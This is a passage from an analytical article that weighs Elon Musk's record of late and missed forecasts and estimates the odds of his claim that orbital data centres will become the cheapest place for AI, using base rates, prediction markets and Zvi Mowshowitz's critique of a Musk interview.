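| April 2022 | Optimus in production | End of 2023 | Early production in 2026 | Nearly 3 years |
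| April 2024 | Optimus on sale to other companies | End of 2025 | Not yet; Musk now expects late 2027 | 11 months so far |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | 11 months so far |
| August 2025 | xAI releases Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Not out by mid-November 2026 | 11 months so far |

Two of the twelve forecasts came true on time, five came true late and five haven't come true yet. The median delay for the late ones is four and a half years. Verdict records the Mars and half-the-population forecasts. The robotaxi forecast appears in SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?*, a 2019 report in which Musk says, "Sometimes I'm not on time," but adds that he gets it done. MuskOmeter's data only partly support his claim that he gets it done. Of the 60 predictions it lists as late or failed, 14 have come true so far.

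The AI forecast is the hardest to judge, because "smarter" can mean many things and models now beat experts at some tasks while failing at easier ones. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Musk's 2024 statement, which also includes a guess that AI would exceed all humans together in five years, or April 2029. In the interview, 22 months later, he said maybe five or six more years, or February 2031 to February 2032. The predicted date had moved back by 22 to 34 months, so it was no closer than in 2024.

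At the end of August 2026, Musk also set a new date for digital work, posting that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. This is more ambitious than his forecast to Patel, which was human emulation by the end of 2026, so it isn't simply the old forecast with a later date.

### Late, but against the odds

Musk's record looks better on whether something will happen than on when. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, then the leading commercial launch company, said SpaceX was selling a dream. SpaceX landed its first orbital booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, reached orbit almost five years behind schedule, according to Universe Magazine's *Chronicles of space promises*, but that success led to the NASA contracts on which the company grew.

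Tesla's manufacturing delays have been shorter. Musk wanted the company to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, and it reached that rate the following summer, according to Fortune (2026). In 2014 Tesla planned to build 500,000 cars a year by 2020. Musk moved the date up to 2018, but Tesla built only about 255,000 cars that year. It built just over 500,000 in 2020, as originally planned.

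Musk has also run ahead of a long deadline. A 2012 stock plan gave him ten years to reach 20 milestones for Tesla's products and market value, and he had reached 12 of them by April 2016, according to Fortune (2016). Tesla's board designed the plan as pay, not as a forecast, but his progress suggests that Musk's companies can keep to schedules that have some slack, which the three-year schedule for orbital computing does not.

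### The odds for the 36-month prediction

Musk's on-time rate of 16% gives a first estimate for his claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. At that rate, the odds of success are 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.19 to 1.

The cost models then count against it, because none of those that estimate a date has orbit becoming cheaper by February 2029. Suppose that evidence this unfavourable turns up four times as often for predictions that fail as for those that succeed. The odds then fall to

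$$0.19 \div 4 \approx 0.05,$$

which is a probability of about 5%. Starting from MuskOmeter's rate gives 3%, and starting from the Times's gives 12%. The factor of four is a judgement. With a factor of two, the range would be 6 to 21%.

MuskOmeter found that Musk's late successes took about twice as long as he had promised. At that rate, orbital computing would become cheapest around February 2032, after 72 months instead of 36. The Falcon Heavy rocket is a closer comparison because SpaceX promised it over a similar period. In April 2011 Musk announced a first flight in 2013, at most 33 months away, but the rocket flew in February 2018, after 82 months. The same proportional delay would make orbital computing cheapest around August 2033, after about 90 months.

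Both dates apply only if the predicted event eventually happens. The multiples come only from projects that Musk's companies finished, so they leave out the ones that may never work.

### What the markets say

In February 2026, Mowshowitz responded to the 36-month prediction by citing odds of 19% on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. He did not quote the question, and the odds depend heavily on what would count as a yes.

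Another Manifold market, *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?*, has clear rules. Data centres more than 100 kilometres up must together be able to draw at least 10 GW for AI work. Solar panels don't count towards the total, and each facility has to run continuously for at least 30 days. In March 2026 traders gave this a 4% chance by the end of 2028, 8% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2035.

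The 4% is probably too low for Musk's claim about cost, because orbit could become the cheapest place for AI before anyone had 10 GW there. The market is much stronger evidence against his forecast of a few hundred gigawatts a year by February 2031, since traders gave only a 13% chance that even 10 GW in total would be in orbit by the end of 2031.

These markets are small, and their prices are sometimes inconsistent. Manifold traders gave a 35% chance to a 100-megawatt data centre in space before 2031, but only 26% to SpaceX or xAI having one with 10,000 advanced GPUs by 2032. The second should probably be more likely, because a 100-megawatt site would hold several times that many GPUs and SpaceX is the company most likely to build it. In May, trades listed by Struct put the chance of an AI data centre in space by the end of 2027 at about 28%, but those bets were for as little as $5. All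 these prices date from before Starship reached orbit and SpaceX got its licence, and both events should have raised them somewhat.

### Mowshowitz's review

Mowshowitz goes through the interview roughly in order, summarising or quoting Musk and commenting underneath. He skips some points, but he quotes whole exchanges from the discussion of AI's values because a summary might seem unfair. He adds a postscript on safety at xAI and on Musk's insults towards Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's character at Anthropic.

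Mowshowitz reads Musk with "bounded distrust", a term the blogger Scott Alexander coined in 2022 for a way of reading news sources that mislead in predictable ways. A reader who knows where a source tends to mislead can still learn from the rest. Mowshowitz calls Musk an unreliable narrator and separates Musk's sincere but mistaken beliefs from falsehoods that are useful to him and from things he says in anger. A timeline from Musk "means nothing", Mowshowitz writes, while other kinds of statement deserve varying degrees of trust.

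This is a sensible way to read the interview, but Mowshowitz never says which kinds of statement deserve more trust. Musk's engineering figures probably do, since most of those for orbital computing hold up. His admissions that hurt his own case probably do too, such as that the TeraFab might fail or that Optimus's hand is very hard to build. His claims about people he is fighting, such as the supposed fraudsters who resisted DOGE, deserve much less trust.

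Musk's dates are poor estimates of when something will happen, but they are useful as the earliest it is likely to happen. They also show where he is about to spend money, and some of his projects would hardly exist if he hadn't committed to them.

Mowshowitz is strongest on AI's values, where he explains why each step in Musk's argument doesn't follow from the one before. He is weaker on hardware. His main reply to the 36-month prediction is "No", followed by the 19% figure, but a chance of about one in five hardly justifies a flat no. He also objects that everything has to be launched into space, but doesn't estimate the cost. He dismisses Musk's account of turbine shortages because he can't trust Musk, although he could have checked it against the order books that turbine makers publish. He disputes the claim that Tesla makes the safest car by reporting which brands four chatbots picked.

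He mostly accepts Musk's plan to train robots through practice and simulation, likes his habit of questioning engineers directly instead of relying on their managers' summaries, and admits that aggressive deadlines get results. But he thinks a company should set 50% deadlines only if it is willing to miss half of them, and he calls the approach "almost optimized to get us all killed" when applied to AI. The worry is reasonable, because a team rushing to release a model can save time by skipping safety tests, and the damage may not show until later.

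He also suggests that one reason Musk's forecasts go wrong is that people who fear a powerful boss tell him what he wants to hear. Musk told his hosts that he guards against this with weekly reviews that engineers can't prepare for, and that he plots their progress in his head. If those reviews work as he describes, he should know when a project is slipping, which makes his public dates harder to excuse.

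### Other reactions

Several analysts took the orbital plan more seriously than Mowshowitz did. Nishball and colleagues open their study with Musk's five-year forecast, and Forethought set out to assess how much of the plan was hype. Both accept much of Musk's reasoning and disagree with him mainly about the date.

In June 2026, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, dismissed the idea of data centres in orbit and preferred to build as much as possible on Earth now, according to a Fortune headline. SoftBank has invested heavily in OpenAI and in data centres on the ground, so Son has as much reason to doubt orbital data centres as Musk has to promote them.

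The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in September that most of the press doesn't know how to handle Musk's predictions. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars that AI would not meet Musk's deadlines, and says Musk never replied. Marcus has long doubted that today's methods will produce human-level AI. A missed deadline in 2025 also doesn't show what models will do by the end of 2027. But a public bet would have shown how confident Musk is in his own dates.

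The Daily Beast reports that Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and former friend of Musk's, told the Times that Musk has become "not too careful" about the truth in recent years. Verdict sees some merit in the pressure his deadlines create. An impossible deadline can help engineers find a faster method, but it is less useful to investors, who might buy shares because they believe it.
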